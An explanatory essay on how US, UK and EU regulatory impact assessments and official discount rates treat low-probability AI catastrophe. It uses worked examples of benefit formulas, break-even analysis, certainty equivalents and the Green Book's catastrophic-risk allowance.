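# How official regulatory impact assessments treat low-probability AI catastrophe

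## What is a regulatory impact assessment, and where would a catastrophe probability enter it?

A regulatory impact assessment is the official document in which a government sets out the expected costs and benefits of a proposed rule and its alternatives. In the United States it is called a regulatory impact analysis. Officials write it before they make the rule and usually publish it, so that legislators, firms and the public can examine and dispute the reasoning. US executive agencies have had to compare the costs and benefits of their major decisions for over 40 years, as the Harvard benefit-cost specialist Lisa Robinson notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough* (2025).

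Most assessments deal with familiar harms such as dirty air or unsafe vehicles, but some researchers and developers fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning a very large loss of life or wealth. Official definitions of AI catastrophe range from dozens of deaths to human extinction, so a probability means little without a stated severity. Such an event belongs to the tail of a probability distribution, which covers rare, very large losses. An assessor who wants to count preventing a catastrophe as a benefit needs to know its probability, and cannot get that from accident records.

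### The parts of an assessment

Suppose that a labour ministry wants to require guards on industrial presses. Its assessment opens with the problem: presses kill and injure workers, and employers have not fixed this on their own. British departments follow the UK government's *Better Regulation Framework* (2023), which has this part cover the issue, why government needs to act and the consequences of not acting. The framework also requires any risk of leaving things unregulated to be "credible and real". Accident reports from factories easily meet that standard of evidence, but it is much less clear what would meet it for an event that has never happened.

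The assessor then sets the baseline, a forecast of what would happen without the rule. If employers are already replacing old presses with guarded ones, deaths will fall anyway, and the ministry cannot credit that fall to its rule. A baseline can also get worse over time. Under the 2023 draft of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on regulatory analysis, an agency that expects a harm to grow more severe should include that growth in its baseline (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023).

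Existing law also complicates the baseline. If a statute already requires guards and the ministry's rule mostly repeats it, the rule has almost no benefit when the baseline includes the statute, but every death avoided counts as a benefit when the baseline leaves it out. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the 2003 Circular recommended leaving the statute out for such rules, but allowed an agency to assess the parts under its own discretion against existing law if it could separate them out.

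The ministry then lists its options, including voluntary standards and doing nothing, and estimates the costs and benefits of each. Analysts sometimes disagree about which effects count as costs and which as benefits. Robinson suggests treating the inputs a rule requires, such as labour and materials, as costs, and the outcomes, such as fewer deaths, as benefits. An offsetting effect is counted in the same category as the effect it offsets. If the guards cause a few new injuries, those injuries are subtracted from the benefits rather than added to the costs.

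Some of these effects are given a money value and others are not. The ministry might put a price on the deaths avoided (a monetised effect), count the hand injuries avoided without pricing them, and only describe the relief of working beside a safer machine. The last two are non-monetised effects. Under UK government guidance, assessments should use money values where possible, otherwise numbers, and in some cases a description. American practice also allows all three. Executive Order 12866, the 1993 order that governs US regulatory review, requires agencies to weigh effects that are hard to quantify "but nevertheless essential to consider" (quoted in Dudley, 2023, *Public Interest Comment on The Office of Management and Budget's Proposed Revisions*).

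The document ends with a summary table. US agencies complete an accounting statement, which the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act requires (Bolten, 2003, *OMB Circular No. A-4, "Regulatory Analysis"*). British departments fill in a two-part scorecard. The first part gives the money totals, including the net present social value, which is all monetised benefits minus all monetised costs in today's money. The second part covers wider effects, such as those on trade and innovation, which departments can mark simply as "uncertain".

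When a British department first settles on regulation, the rules require it to quantify the costs to business, even if it has only a best estimate. It may leave other effects, including benefits, unquantified. One sensible reason for this is that firms can usually say what compliance would cost them. But it means that a rule meant mainly to prevent a rare disaster can reach its first review with its benefit described only in words, even though its costs have been quantified.

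### Who writes it and who checks it

The department that wants the rule writes the assessment, and a separate body checks it. In the United States, that body is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. The agency prepares its analysis before it sends the rule to OIRA, according to the website PolicyRisk. In the European Union, departments of the European Commission write the assessment, and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, made up of Commission officials and experts recruited from outside, gives an opinion on the draft. If the opinion is negative, the draft normally goes back to the department for more work.

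In Britain, impact assessments are checked by the Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent advisory body set up in 2009. It gives a green or red rating to the case for regulating, the range of options and the choice among them, and it grades the analysis of wider effects on a four-point scale from "good" to "very weak". A department that receives a red rating may still ask ministers for approval, as long as it makes the committee's concerns clear. The committee's job is to assess the quality of the evidence, according to its *Evidence Parliament can trust* (2026), and it does not advise Parliament on whether to pass a law.

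The committee's future was in doubt for part of 2026. City AM's *Business groups warn against axing 'fundamental' red tape watchdog* reported that eight industry bodies had protested against plans to abolish it. In March, a finance ministry official told lawmakers that the government had made no decision (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt considers axing regulatory watchdog; signals no final decision*). The committee was still operating in November.

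All three bodies review someone else's analysis. They can object that a department has ignored a danger or explained it badly, but the department itself would have to come up with the probability of catastrophe.

Whether anyone writes an assessment depends on the kind of law. Executive Order 12866 applies to executive agencies when they make rules, but not to Congress or state legislatures. Congress can pass a statute without a comparable study of social costs and benefits, although the Congressional Budget Office estimates effects on the federal budget. Some American AI measures have no assessment for this reason, and others because of specific exemptions.

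In the EU, the Commission's assessments instead accompany its proposals for legislation. The European Parliament and the Council of member states can then heavily amend a proposal, and they rarely assess their own amendments, so the final law may contain duties that the assessment did not cover.

The United Kingdom covers both kinds of law. The OECD's country profile, *United Kingdom*, records that a full assessment is required for measures above a cost threshold and for those made through primary legislation. The threshold is a net direct cost or saving to business of £10 million a year, so it does not take into account the harm that a measure might prevent. A measure below the threshold with very high wider impacts can still be scrutinised, but only if the department and the committee's secretariat both agree.

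### The benefit formula

For a rule that makes a harmful event less likely, the core of the benefit estimate is one multiplication:

**yearly benefit = risk reduction × loss**

The risk reduction is the fall in the yearly probability of the event that is due to the rule. It has two components:

**risk reduction = baseline probability × share of it that the rule removes**

So the assessor needs to estimate how likely the event is without the rule, by what fraction the rule would reduce that likelihood, and how large the loss would be.

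Assessors price a death using the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 press operators would each pay $100 a year to lower their own risk of dying that year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million. This is a round number for illustration, and official values differ by country and agency. The figure adds up what many people would pay for small reductions in risk, not what one person would accept in exchange for dying, so it may not suit a disaster that kills a large part of the population at once.

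The press rule covers the country's 200,000 presses. Accident records show about 20 deaths a year, or 1 for every 10,000 presses. Factories that already use guards have 60% fewer deaths than similar factories without them. For a single press, the yearly benefit is 1/10,000 × 60% × $10 million, or $600, and a guard costs $300 a year. Across all the presses, the rule has benefits of $120 million a year and costs $60 million.

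The ministry can also use the records to check how reliable its estimate is. If yearly deaths over the past decade ranged from 16 to 24, the benefit is between $96 million and $144 million, which exceeds the cost even at the low end. The ministry may have overestimated how well the guards work, perhaps because careful employers bought them first. But the benefit would still equal the cost if the guards were half as effective as estimated, 30% instead of 60%. So even a critic who disputes every input should accept that the rule is probably worth having.

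### The inputs that are missing for AI

The same steps apply to a hypothetical AI rule that requires developers to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities. The rule costs $50 million a year and is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill one million people. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $10 trillion.

The first gap is the baseline probability. No such catastrophe has happened, and the systems that might cause one change from year to year, so even the past data that exist are a poor guide to the future. If the danger grows as the systems become more capable, the assessor needs a probability for each year of the forecast instead of a single yearly figure.

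The share of the risk that the rule would remove is at least as hard to estimate, and a survey of experts on how likely catastrophe is would not supply it. A guard prevents injury directly by keeping a hand out of a press, but a testing rule prevents a disaster only if the test reveals the danger, the developer acts on the result, and no other developer, perhaps in another country, goes on to cause the same disaster. The share also depends on the baseline. If the leading developers already run such tests voluntarily, only the extra testing counts as an effect of the rule. Some of the voluntary testing may be early compliance with a rule that firms expect, and Robinson warns that counting early compliance could mislead readers about what the agency's decision achieves. The share could be negative if the rule pushed development towards less careful firms.

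An assessor can pick one size of loss and multiply, but the result covers only accidents of that severity. An accident that kills fifty people is presumably far more likely than one that kills a million, and the rule may do more to prevent one than the other. A full estimate would repeat the multiplication for each level of severity and add up the results, so the assessor would need a separate probability for every level and a separate figure for the share of the risk the rule would remove.

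These gaps matter because the estimated benefit depends heavily on the baseline probability. Suppose the rule removes 10% of the risk. If the baseline probability is 1 in 1,000 a year, the benefit is $1 billion a year, twenty times the cost. If it is 1 in 1,000,000, the benefit is $1 million a year, a fiftieth of the cost. No evidence comparable to the accident records rules out either probability.

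Waiting for evidence helps less with the AI rule than with the press rule. British law requires departments to review many regulations within five years, but the reviews are often late. Gibson (2026), in *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations*, counted 40 overdue reviews in November, down from 47 in May. If the reviews were on time, the one for the press rule could compare deaths before and after. The one for the AI rule would most likely find no catastrophe, which would be very weak evidence that the rule worked. Even without any rule, a constant risk of 1 in 1,000 a year leaves a 99.5% chance of five years without a catastrophe. Reviewers could still learn whether developers ran the tests and what the tests found, but that is only indirect evidence of the share of the risk the rule removes.

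### Four ways to treat the tail

Faced with these gaps, an assessor can do one of four things. The figures in the table belong to the invented AI rule.

| Treatment | What the document contains | Effect on the monetised total |
|---|---|---|
| Omit it | No mention of catastrophe | None |
| Describe it in words | An account of the danger, with no number for it in the calculation | None |
| Calculate a break-even value | The risk reduction at which the rule would cover its costs: $50 million ÷ $10 trillion, or 1 in 200,000 a year | None, but readers can compare the value with their own estimate |
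| Adopt a probability | A baseline probability and a share removed, or the risk reduction itself | Adds the expected loss avoided to the benefits |

Some documents do not fit neatly into one row. An assessor may quote an outside estimate of the chance of catastrophe in the background pages but leave it out of the calculations. This counts as description, because deleting the quotation would not change the net benefit. A range of probabilities counts as adoption if the assessor uses it to calculate the benefit total, even without choosing a single value from the range. The break-even value is easy to misread because it is also a probability, but it is an output of the calculation, not an input. An official who publishes a break-even value of "1 in 200,000" is not claiming that the rule achieves it.

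Effects described only in words may still decide whether a rule is approved. Dudley, a former head of OIRA, stresses that the analysis informs policy but does not determine it, and officials may approve a rule whose monetised costs exceed its monetised benefits if they judge that the unmonetised effects make up the difference. Missing numbers are not unique to AI. Robinson points out that the analyses of some major US regulations contain no quantitative estimate of benefits.

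## What does US guidance tell agencies to do about catastrophic risk?

US agencies follow Circular A-4 when they analyze regulations. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced the 2003 version in November 2023 and restored it in early 2025. Neither version has a section on catastrophic risk, so an agency that wants to count a small chance of AI catastrophe has to use the general instructions on uncertainty, effects without a dollar value, and whose losses count. The 2023 version would have given catastrophe more weight in some analyses, mainly by changing how agencies value a risk once they have a probability for it.

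### The 2003 instructions

Under the 2003 text, how thoroughly an agency must analyse uncertainty depends on the size of the rule. For a smaller rule, the agency can describe the main uncertainties and rerun the calculation with different assumptions, as the labour ministry did when it asked what would happen if press guards worked half as well. For a rule with economic effects of $1 billion a year or more, OMB requires a formal probability analysis. The agency assigns probabilities to the possible values of each uncertain input, combines the inputs, often by computer simulation, and reports the average net benefit and the spread of possible results. If data are scarce, it can ask experts to estimate the probabilities.

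That threshold is awkward for a rule against catastrophe, because the agency would need some estimate of the probability before it could tell whether it had to analyse that probability formally. The invented AI testing rule would just reach the threshold if the baseline probability of the disaster were 1 in 1,000 a year, and would fall far short if it were 1 in 1,000,000. An agency that left catastrophe out altogether would count only the $50 million cost and would not have to do a formal analysis.

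When the science is too weak to support any probabilities, the 2003 text also lets the agency present a few plausible scenarios without estimating how likely each one is, along with any information that might help readers judge between them. For the AI rule, one scenario might involve no catastrophe, so the testing would cost $50 million a year and prevent nothing. In another, the testing might avert a loss of $10 trillion. An official who has only those two figures cannot tell whether the rule is worth its cost.

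*Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, called OMB's guidance on this problem vague and said it may have been behind the research even in 2003. The post was mainly about climate tipping points. It also acknowledged that decision science had no agreed method for analysing uncertain catastrophic outcomes, so OMB had no standard method to put in the circular.

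In 2003, OMB made risk neutrality the default for agencies that have probabilities to work with. A risk-neutral person cares only about the average outcome, so they regard a certain loss of $300 and a 1% chance of losing $30,000 as equally bad. OMB allowed agencies to make a different assumption if they explained why. It recommended a break-even analysis for important effects that agencies could not quantify.

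The 2003 text told agencies to focus their main analysis on "benefits and costs that accrue to citizens and residents of the United States" and to report effects beyond US borders separately, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's comparison of that text with the 2023 draft. Suppose that 40,000 of the million people killed in the AI disaster live in the United States, roughly the country's share of the world population. The loss in the main analysis then falls from $10 trillion to $400 billion. To cover its costs, the testing rule would have to lower the yearly probability of the disaster by 1 in 8,000, instead of 1 in 200,000. Counting only US residents therefore makes the required reduction 25 times larger, regardless of how dangerous AI is.

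Under the 2003 text, agencies should analyze a period long enough to cover all the important effects of a rule, with no fixed end date. In practice, the discount rate limits how much distant effects matter.

### A proposal to write catastrophe into the circular

In January 2021 President Biden asked OMB to modernise regulatory review and, among other aims, to promote the interests of future generations. In response, Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, proposed amending Circular A-4 to discuss catastrophic and existential risks explicitly. He used "catastrophic" for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people, far more than the million deaths in the invented example. Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or the loss of humanity's future potential. He treated the two together because policies against one usually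 help against the other and raise similar analytical questions.

He complained that governments tend to ignore such risks. He wrote in 2022 that no public regulatory assessment had tried to calculate the value of regulating misaligned or hostile artificial general intelligence, or of mitigating pandemics. He also pointed out that the Supreme Court had in some circumstances allowed agencies to round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero.

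The amendment would require agencies to apply quantified benefit-cost analysis to policies that bear on extreme risks, and also to make a robust qualitative case for those policies. Phillips-Robins wanted to keep agencies from taking risky actions without studying them, but without demanding a level of certainty that no rule against a catastrophe could meet. The requirement would also cover rules with other purposes. For example, an agency that wanted to speed up the use of powerful AI systems would have to consider whether its rule made a catastrophe more likely.

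The amendment goes further on quantification than the 2003 text, which lets an agency stop at scenarios when it cannot defend a probability. Phillips-Robins disagrees with stopping there because he thinks an official who chooses any policy, including doing nothing, already relies on an implicit probability. But he also distrusts calculations that depend on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, partly because the distribution of losses may have a fat tail, so he wants agencies to make the case in words. For the AI testing rule, an agency would have to explain how testing prevents a disaster. It would need the same reasoning to estimate the share of risk that the rule removes.

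Phillips-Robins considers the precautionary principle as an alternative. He mostly discusses a form called maxmin, in which the official chooses the option with the least bad worst case. In his example, maxmin requires a regulator to reject a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives, because there is a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term problem. The principle is also hard to apply when either choice could lead to disaster, as when research on new pathogens might prevent a pandemic or start one. In most real cases, no available policy removes the worst case entirely, so maxmin doesn't rank the options.

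He also proposed two measures outside Circular A-4, because the circular covers only official rulemaking. Much of what the federal government does about extreme risks, such as funding pathogen research or keeping nuclear weapons safe, is not rulemaking. The first measure, a set of non-binding principles, would encourage agencies to keep a register of relevant risks and tell them not to dismiss a risk merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold. The second, an executive order, would require agencies with relevant risks to send the White House a yearly plan with expert estimates of how likely and how large each threat is.

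The yearly plan might have helped regulatory analysis more than the amendment itself. An agency assessing an AI rule could have started from an official risk estimate, with its uncertainty stated, instead of producing one during a single rulemaking. It would still have had to work out how much of that risk its rule removed.

### What OMB changed in 2023

OMB published a draft revision of *Circular A-4* in April 2023, received 4,498 public comments, had nine outside experts review the text and issued the final version on 9 November. The first pages of the draft state that when an agency cannot put a money value on every important effect, the option with the largest monetised net benefit may not be the best one for society. This matters for any rule against a rare disaster. OMB told agencies to use professional judgement about the effects they could not monetise, to explain why those effects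 mattered and to consider how they might change the ranking of the options.

The draft also warned that relying on a "materially incomplete" monetised analysis could mislead readers. OMB removed that sentence from the final version but kept a similar warning, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

Cost-effectiveness analysis divides the cost of a rule by a physical result such as lives saved. In the draft, OMB suggested this method for cases in which an agency cannot put a money value on the main benefit, but preferred final outcomes such as lives saved to intermediate ones such as tons of pollution avoided. An agency could easily count the AI models that developers tested, an intermediate outcome. To count lives saved, it would still need the missing estimate of how much the rule reduces risk, which benefit-cost analysis also requires.

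No heading in OMB's final *Circular No. A-4* (2023) mentions catastrophe or extinction, though the body could still use either term. The circular has sections on effects on small businesses and on children's health, but none on extreme risks. The April 2023 executive order on regulatory review also left out the yearly risk plan that Phillips-Robins had wanted. During the revision, OMB did comment on the risk of societal extinction in connection with discount rates.

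OMB also changed how it treats the distant future. The final text has a separate heading for the period an analysis covers, and it drops the 7% discount rate that agencies had used alongside a lower one. According to the National Law Review, the new default rate began at 2.0% and fell to 1.1% for effects from 2164 to 2172.

### From expected losses to certainty equivalents

In the most relevant change, OMB dropped the statement that risk neutrality is generally appropriate and told agencies to value uncertain effects by their certainty equivalents. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a risk-averse person would accept in place of an uncertain one. The revision brought back an instruction to use certainty equivalents from OMB's 1996 guidance, the precursor of the 2003 circular.

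Suppose a person consumes $60,000 of goods and services a year and faces a 1% chance of losing half of that. The expected loss is 1% of $30,000, or $300, and a risk-neutral analysis would value the risk at that amount. But losing $30,000 would hurt her more than 100 times as much as losing $300, because she would have to give up necessities as well as luxuries, so she would pay more than $300 to avoid the risk.

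How much more depends on how quickly an extra dollar gains value as she becomes poorer. Economists often describe this with a single number, constant relative risk aversion. At a value of 1.4, an extra dollar is worth about 2.6 times as much to her when her consumption has halved. The sure level of consumption that she would find as good as the gamble is:

**$60,000 × (0.99 + 0.01 × 2^0.4)^(−1/0.4) ≈ $59,523**

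The 0.4 in the formula is 1.4 minus one. The certainty-equivalent loss is $60,000 minus $59,523, or about $477. She would pay up to that amount to remove a risk with an expected loss of $300, and the extra $177 is what she would pay to avoid the uncertainty.

OMB derived the 1.4 to set weights that let agencies value a dollar more when it goes to a poor household than when it goes to a rich one. The same curve can also describe attitudes to risk, since both problems depend on how much an extra dollar matters at different levels of consumption. But people's choices about their own risks might yield a different number.

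The assumed level of risk aversion matters most for unlikely, very large losses. Each risk in the table has an expected loss of $300 for the same person, and the last three columns show what she would pay to avoid it at three levels of risk aversion.

| Risk to a person consuming $60,000 | Risk neutral | Risk aversion of 1 | Risk aversion of 1.4 | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of losing a tenth | $300 | $315 | $322 | $331 |
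| 1% chance of losing half | $300 | $414 | $477 | $594 |
| 1 in 190 chance of losing 95% | $300 | $939 | $1,789 | $5,455 |

For the mild risk, an agency could use any of these risk-aversion values and get almost the same answer. For the near-total loss, the certainty equivalent at 1.4 is about six times the expected loss, and raising the value from 1 to 2 multiplies the certainty equivalent by nearly six. So the 2023 method would have made little difference to ordinary rules but a large difference to rules against ruinous losses, where the result would also have depended heavily on the analyst's assumption about risk aversion.

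There is a sensible argument for risk neutrality in many ordinary cases, because people can pool their risks. If a million people each face a separate 1% chance of losing $30,000 in a given year, about 10,000 of them will lose it. Each person could pay $300 into a common fund to cover the losses, and nobody would need to bear the risk. But a catastrophe that hits everyone at once leaves nobody to pay into the fund. The case for certainty equivalents is therefore strongest for events like an AI catastrophe.

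They would still not have closed the main gap in the assessment, because the calculation needs a probability as an input, such as the 1% used here. Without one, an agency can calculate neither a certainty equivalent nor an expected loss. Even the factor of six is small next to the thousandfold difference between a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 1,000,000. An agency also could not simply multiply the $10 trillion loss in the AI example by six, because the table is about lost consumption, while the $10 trillion comes from the value of a statistical life, which already reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks to their own lives.

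### The objections, and what OMB did with them

OMB maintained that risk aversion is distinct from the precautionary principle. A risk-averse agency can still decide that a precaution costs too much, as the $60,000 example shows. With risk aversion of 1.4, the person would pay $477 to remove the 1% risk but would refuse to pay $500. If the probability fell to 0.1%, she would pay only about a tenth as much. Under maxmin, she would pay any amount up to $30,000 whatever the probability, because her worst case without the protection is a loss of $30,000.

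In her comment on the draft (GW Regulatory Studies Center 2023), former OIRA head Susan Dudley welcomed some of the updates but argued that parts of the guidance departed from the best available economics. She thought the circular would last only if OMB kept to widely accepted methods and insisted that agencies disclose their assumptions about uncertain future effects. Disclosure matters a great deal for certainty equivalents, because a reader who saw only the $5,455 in the table would not know that a different and equally ordinary assumption gives $939.

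The geographic changes brought a more detailed exchange. OMB (2023), in its *Explanation and Response to Public Input*, said that the main analysis could often continue to focus on US citizens and residents. It also listed situations in which an agency might include effects on foreigners living abroad:

- The effects abroad help to estimate effects on Americans that are hard to measure directly.
- They stand in for national interests, such as security or diplomacy, that effects on particular Americans do not fully capture.
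- Counting global effects may encourage other countries to regulate the same problem.
- Legal obligations require or support a global calculation.

An AI testing rule could plausibly qualify on several of these grounds. If a model developed abroad could cause the same disaster, Americans would benefit when other governments adopted similar tests. An agency might then count all one million deaths in its main analysis, and the break-even risk reduction would fall from 1 in 8,000 back to 1 in 200,000. But the agency would need some evidence that other governments were likely to respond.

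Arthur Fraas and his co-authors wanted a stricter test, under which agencies would count foreign reductions only if they were backed by a binding agreement, and would ignore goals and pledges. OMB replied that the legal form of a commitment was only one piece of evidence about what a government would do, and that agencies should judge foreign policies by the same standards as those of US states. A coalition of 29 business organisations argued that other countries might benefit from American regulation without regulating anything themselves. OMB accepted that this could happen and told agencies to assess it case by case.

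The free-riding objection seems to me serious for AI, since a country that skipped the tests might gain a commercial lead and still share in the added safety. OMB's answer allows for this. An agency that expected free-riding would have to leave the foreign response out of its estimate, and might even have to lower the estimate if development moved abroad.

Dudley called the geographic revisions "generally reasonable", but she and the Fraas group both wanted OMB to require a separate estimate for US citizens and residents. A car industry group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, said such an estimate was always feasible, for example from the US share of world population or output. OMB refused to require it in every case, because a population share can be easy to calculate but inaccurate. The 40,000 American deaths in the example show this problem, because an AI disaster that began with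 attacks on American infrastructure could kill far more Americans than a population share would suggest, and one that began elsewhere might kill far fewer.

The Legal Priorities Project, a research group that later became the Institute for Law & AI, also commented on the draft. OMB cited it among those who supported the views that global effects can matter when a rule addresses a global harm, and that closer ties between countries make harm to foreigners a better guide to harm to Americans. The geographic provisions were already in OMB's April draft, so the group's comment cannot have been the source of them.

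OMB therefore adopted only part of what people who wanted the guidance to take extreme risks more seriously had sought. It gave agencies stronger grounds for counting severe losses, harm to people abroad and effects in the distant future, all of which raise the value of preventing a catastrophe. But these are general rules that apply equally to pollution or bank failures, and OMB did not create the dedicated section that Phillips-Robins had wanted.

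### A short period in force

The revised circular applied from 1 March 2024 to analyses that agencies sent to OMB with proposed rules, interim final rules and direct final rules. The last two types take effect without the usual round of comments on a proposal. For other final rules, the circular applied only to analyses that reached OMB from 1 January 2025. An agency that proposed a rule in the summer of 2024 and sent OMB the final version that December would have used the new method for the proposal and could have gone back to the 2003 method for the final rule.

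On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB, in Executive Order 14192, to revoke the 2023 revision and reinstate the 2003 text. *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (Dudley 2025) dates OMB's rescission to February. The 2023 text therefore governed proposed rules for about eleven months and ordinary final rules for roughly one, and a new president took office during that one month. That was too short to show whether agencies would have used certainty equivalents for rare disasters, or how OIRA would have reviewed them.

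The reinstatement brought back the default of risk neutrality, the focus on US citizens and residents, and the 7% discount rate. Under the 2003 text, an agency can still assume risk aversion if it gives its reasons, and it can report deaths abroad. But in the main analysis of the AI testing rule, it would count only the 40,000 Americans and report the other 960,000 people separately.

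## Do official discount rates already assume a chance of catastrophe?

At the 7% rate, restored along with the 2003 circular, preventing a $1 billion loss fifty years from now is worth only $34 million today. One traditional reason for discounting future benefits is that society or the project may end before they arrive. The British rate includes an explicit allowance of 1% a year for this, labelled "catastrophic risk". The allowance combines several risks, and the share that concerns the end of society is unknown, so it doesn't give assessors of AI rules the official probability they lack.

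### How a hazard works as a discount rate

Suppose a government builds a flood barrier that will bring a benefit of £1 billion in 100 years' time, if society still exists then. If society has a 1% chance of ending each year, it has about a 37% chance of lasting 100 years, so the expected benefit is about £370 million. The government would get almost the same answer if it ignored this risk and discounted the £1 billion at 1% a year.

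The hazard rate, h, is the yearly chance that an event occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. For a constant hazard, the expected value of a benefit t years away is:

**benefit × exp(−ht)**

The second term is the survival factor, the probability of lasting t years. If the government also discounts at a rate r for other reasons, it multiplies by exp(−rt) as well. The two terms combine into exp(−(r + h)t), so the hazard h adds to the discount rate. The same formula works for a school that might close or a vaccine that might become obsolete, so a hazard included in a discount rate may have nothing to do with human extinction.

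Uncertainty about the hazard makes the far future count for more. If analysts think that hazards of 0.1% and 1.9% a year are equally likely, the average is 1%. But society's chance of lasting a century is the average of 0.90 and 0.15, or about 0.53, compared with 0.37 if the hazard were known to be 1%. In the dangerous case society probably ends long before the century is over, so most of the distant benefits come from the safe case. The effect is the same as a discount rate that falls over time. British rates do fall over time, and the finance ministry's guidance, *Discounting* (HM Treasury, February 2026), gives uncertainty about the values in its formula as the reason.

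### The parts of the British rate

The Green Book is the UK government's guide to assessing the costs, benefits and risks of its options. Until autumn 2026 its standard discount rate was 3.5% for the first 30 years, which HM Treasury built up from three parts:

**3.5% = 0.5% + 1.0% + (1.0 × 2.0%)**

The 0.5% is pure time preference, society's preference for having benefits now rather than later. The 1.0% is catastrophic risk, written as L in the formula. The last part is a wealth effect: HM Treasury expected consumption per person to grow by 2.0% a year, so an extra pound would matter less to people in the future. The 1.0 is the elasticity of marginal utility, which OMB set at 1.4.

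For effects on health and life, HM Treasury left out the wealth effect, because an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. That left a rate of 1.5%, two-thirds of which was L, the allowance for catastrophe. A rule to prevent AI catastrophe would mostly save lives, so L would have mattered more for it than for a railway. At 1.5%, a life saved in 30 years counts for 0.64 of a life saved today, compared with 0.86 if L is removed.

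### What the 1% covers

HM Treasury says L allows for unpredictable risks that appraisals do not normally include, such as natural disasters with no direct connection to the proposal. L also includes a small premium for what the Treasury calls systemic risk. Most public projects bring larger benefits when the economy is doing well. A new railway, for example, carries more passengers in a boom, when an extra pound matters less to people, so its benefits are worth slightly less than their average suggests. The premium accounts for this lower value and does not measure the probability of any event.

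HM Treasury clearly did not mean the 1.0% in its guidance as a forecast of human extinction, although it describes the figure as a value for "the probability of catastrophic risk". As an annual extinction risk, 1.0% would mean a 26% chance of extinction within 30 years and a 63% chance within a century. In its advice on overseas aid, HM Treasury warns that catastrophic risk can differ significantly between countries and that other discount rates may be appropriate abroad, whereas the chance of human extinction would be the same for every country.

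In December 2025 the government appointed two economists to review the rate and asked them, among other things, whether L still accounted correctly for catastrophic and systemic risk. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, reported that existing guidance treated L as including existential risk, mortality risk and the risk of obsolescence, "each in unspecified quantities". An assessor therefore cannot derive a probability of extinction from L's 1% value, let alone a probability of extinction caused by AI.

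The Stern Review, the 2006 report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the UK government, used a much smaller figure and defined it more clearly. Stern thought it wrong to give people's wellbeing less weight merely because they live later. The main reason he accepted for discounting future wellbeing was that future people might not exist. He assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year for his modelling, rather than deriving it from a study of how humanity might end.

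| Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 100 years | Value today of £1 billion in year 100, discounting for the hazard alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Stern) | 0.90 | £905 million |
| 1.0% (the Green Book's L, read literally) | 0.37 | £368 million |

HM Treasury adopted part of Stern's argument in its guidance. For proposals that run beyond 50 years, it told departments to repeat the calculation without the 0.5% for pure time preference, citing Stern's view that such discounting was not ethically defensible when present generations gain by irreversibly harming future ones. But the repeat calculation starts at 3.0%, which still includes the whole of L, an allowance ten times as large as Stern's extinction hazard.

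### Disasters that lower the rate

Freeman and Groom recommended keeping L at 1% but justifying it solely as a premium for projects that pay off most in good times. The risk of obsolescence would move into each project's benefit forecast, and the rate would no longer cover individual mortality. An economic model that allowed for rare disasters supported a premium of about 0.5%, their survey respondents suggested values closer to 1%, and financial market returns pointed to 1.9%. They chose 1% as a balance of this evidence. None of the three figures is an estimate of how likely society is to end.

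They also proposed a new term of −0.5% for rare disasters. It covers shocks, including deep recessions, that would leave society poorer but not end it. The prospect of such a shock is a reason to save more, whereas a chance of extinction is a reason to save less, since nobody would be alive to use the savings.

At the review's recommended elasticity of 1.25, an extra pound is worth about 2.4 times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a disaster in the next 30 years will halve everyone's consumption. The average value of an extra pound at that date rises by about 7%. If the disaster instead kills everyone, that average value falls by 5%. So the severity of an AI catastrophe determines whether it should raise or lower the discount rate. Society would survive the invented disaster that kills one million people, so the survival factor would not apply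 to it.

With the other changes, including slower expected growth, the recommended rate came to 3%. Freeman and Groom proposed a lower rate of 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, which protect society against severe downturns and bring their largest benefits during them. Their examples include pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. A rule against a survivable AI disaster could fit this description, although a department would need HM Treasury's consent to use the lower rate. A benefit of £1 billion in 30 years would be worth £640 million today at 1.5%, compared with £412 million at 3%.

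The effect on lives saved would be larger. The review would replace the separate health rate with a money value for health, which might grow by about 2% a year. In a social insurance project, discounted at 1.5%, a life saved in 30 years would then count for about 16% more than one saved today. This reasoning depends on poorer people being there to benefit, so it applies to disasters with survivors and doesn't justify a lower rate for extinction.

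HM Treasury published its formal response on 28 October and updated its discounting guidance the same day, as EconoTimes reported in *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026). According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and the chancellor confirmed the cut from 3.5% to 3% in the Budget. The new rate alone does not settle what L now means, because the old formula also gives exactly 3% if expected growth falls from 2.0% to 1.5% and nothing else changes.

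### The American rate comes from bonds

The US rate has no separate term for catastrophe. In its 2023 revision, OMB based its 2% default rate on inflation-adjusted yields on US government bonds, which show what return savers accept for putting off consumption. OMB remarked that pure time preference may partly reflect the risk of societal extinction, but it did not use an estimate of that risk to set the rate.

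Bond yields may still contain some allowance for catastrophe. Investors who feared that the world would end might save less and push yields up, while investors who feared a disaster that they would survive might save more and push yields down. Because these effects could offset each other, an assessor could not tell from a 2% yield how large the allowance was, or whether there was one at all.

The reinstated 2003 text uses two rates, 3% and 7%. The 3% rate also comes from government bonds, and the 7% rate comes from the average pre-tax return on private capital. The change has a large effect on the estimated benefits of a rule that prevents disasters decades from now. The figures below are for a rule that prevents a $1 billion loss in 50 years.

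| Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|
| 2% (2023 text) | $372 million |
| 3% (2003 text, lower rate) | $228 million |
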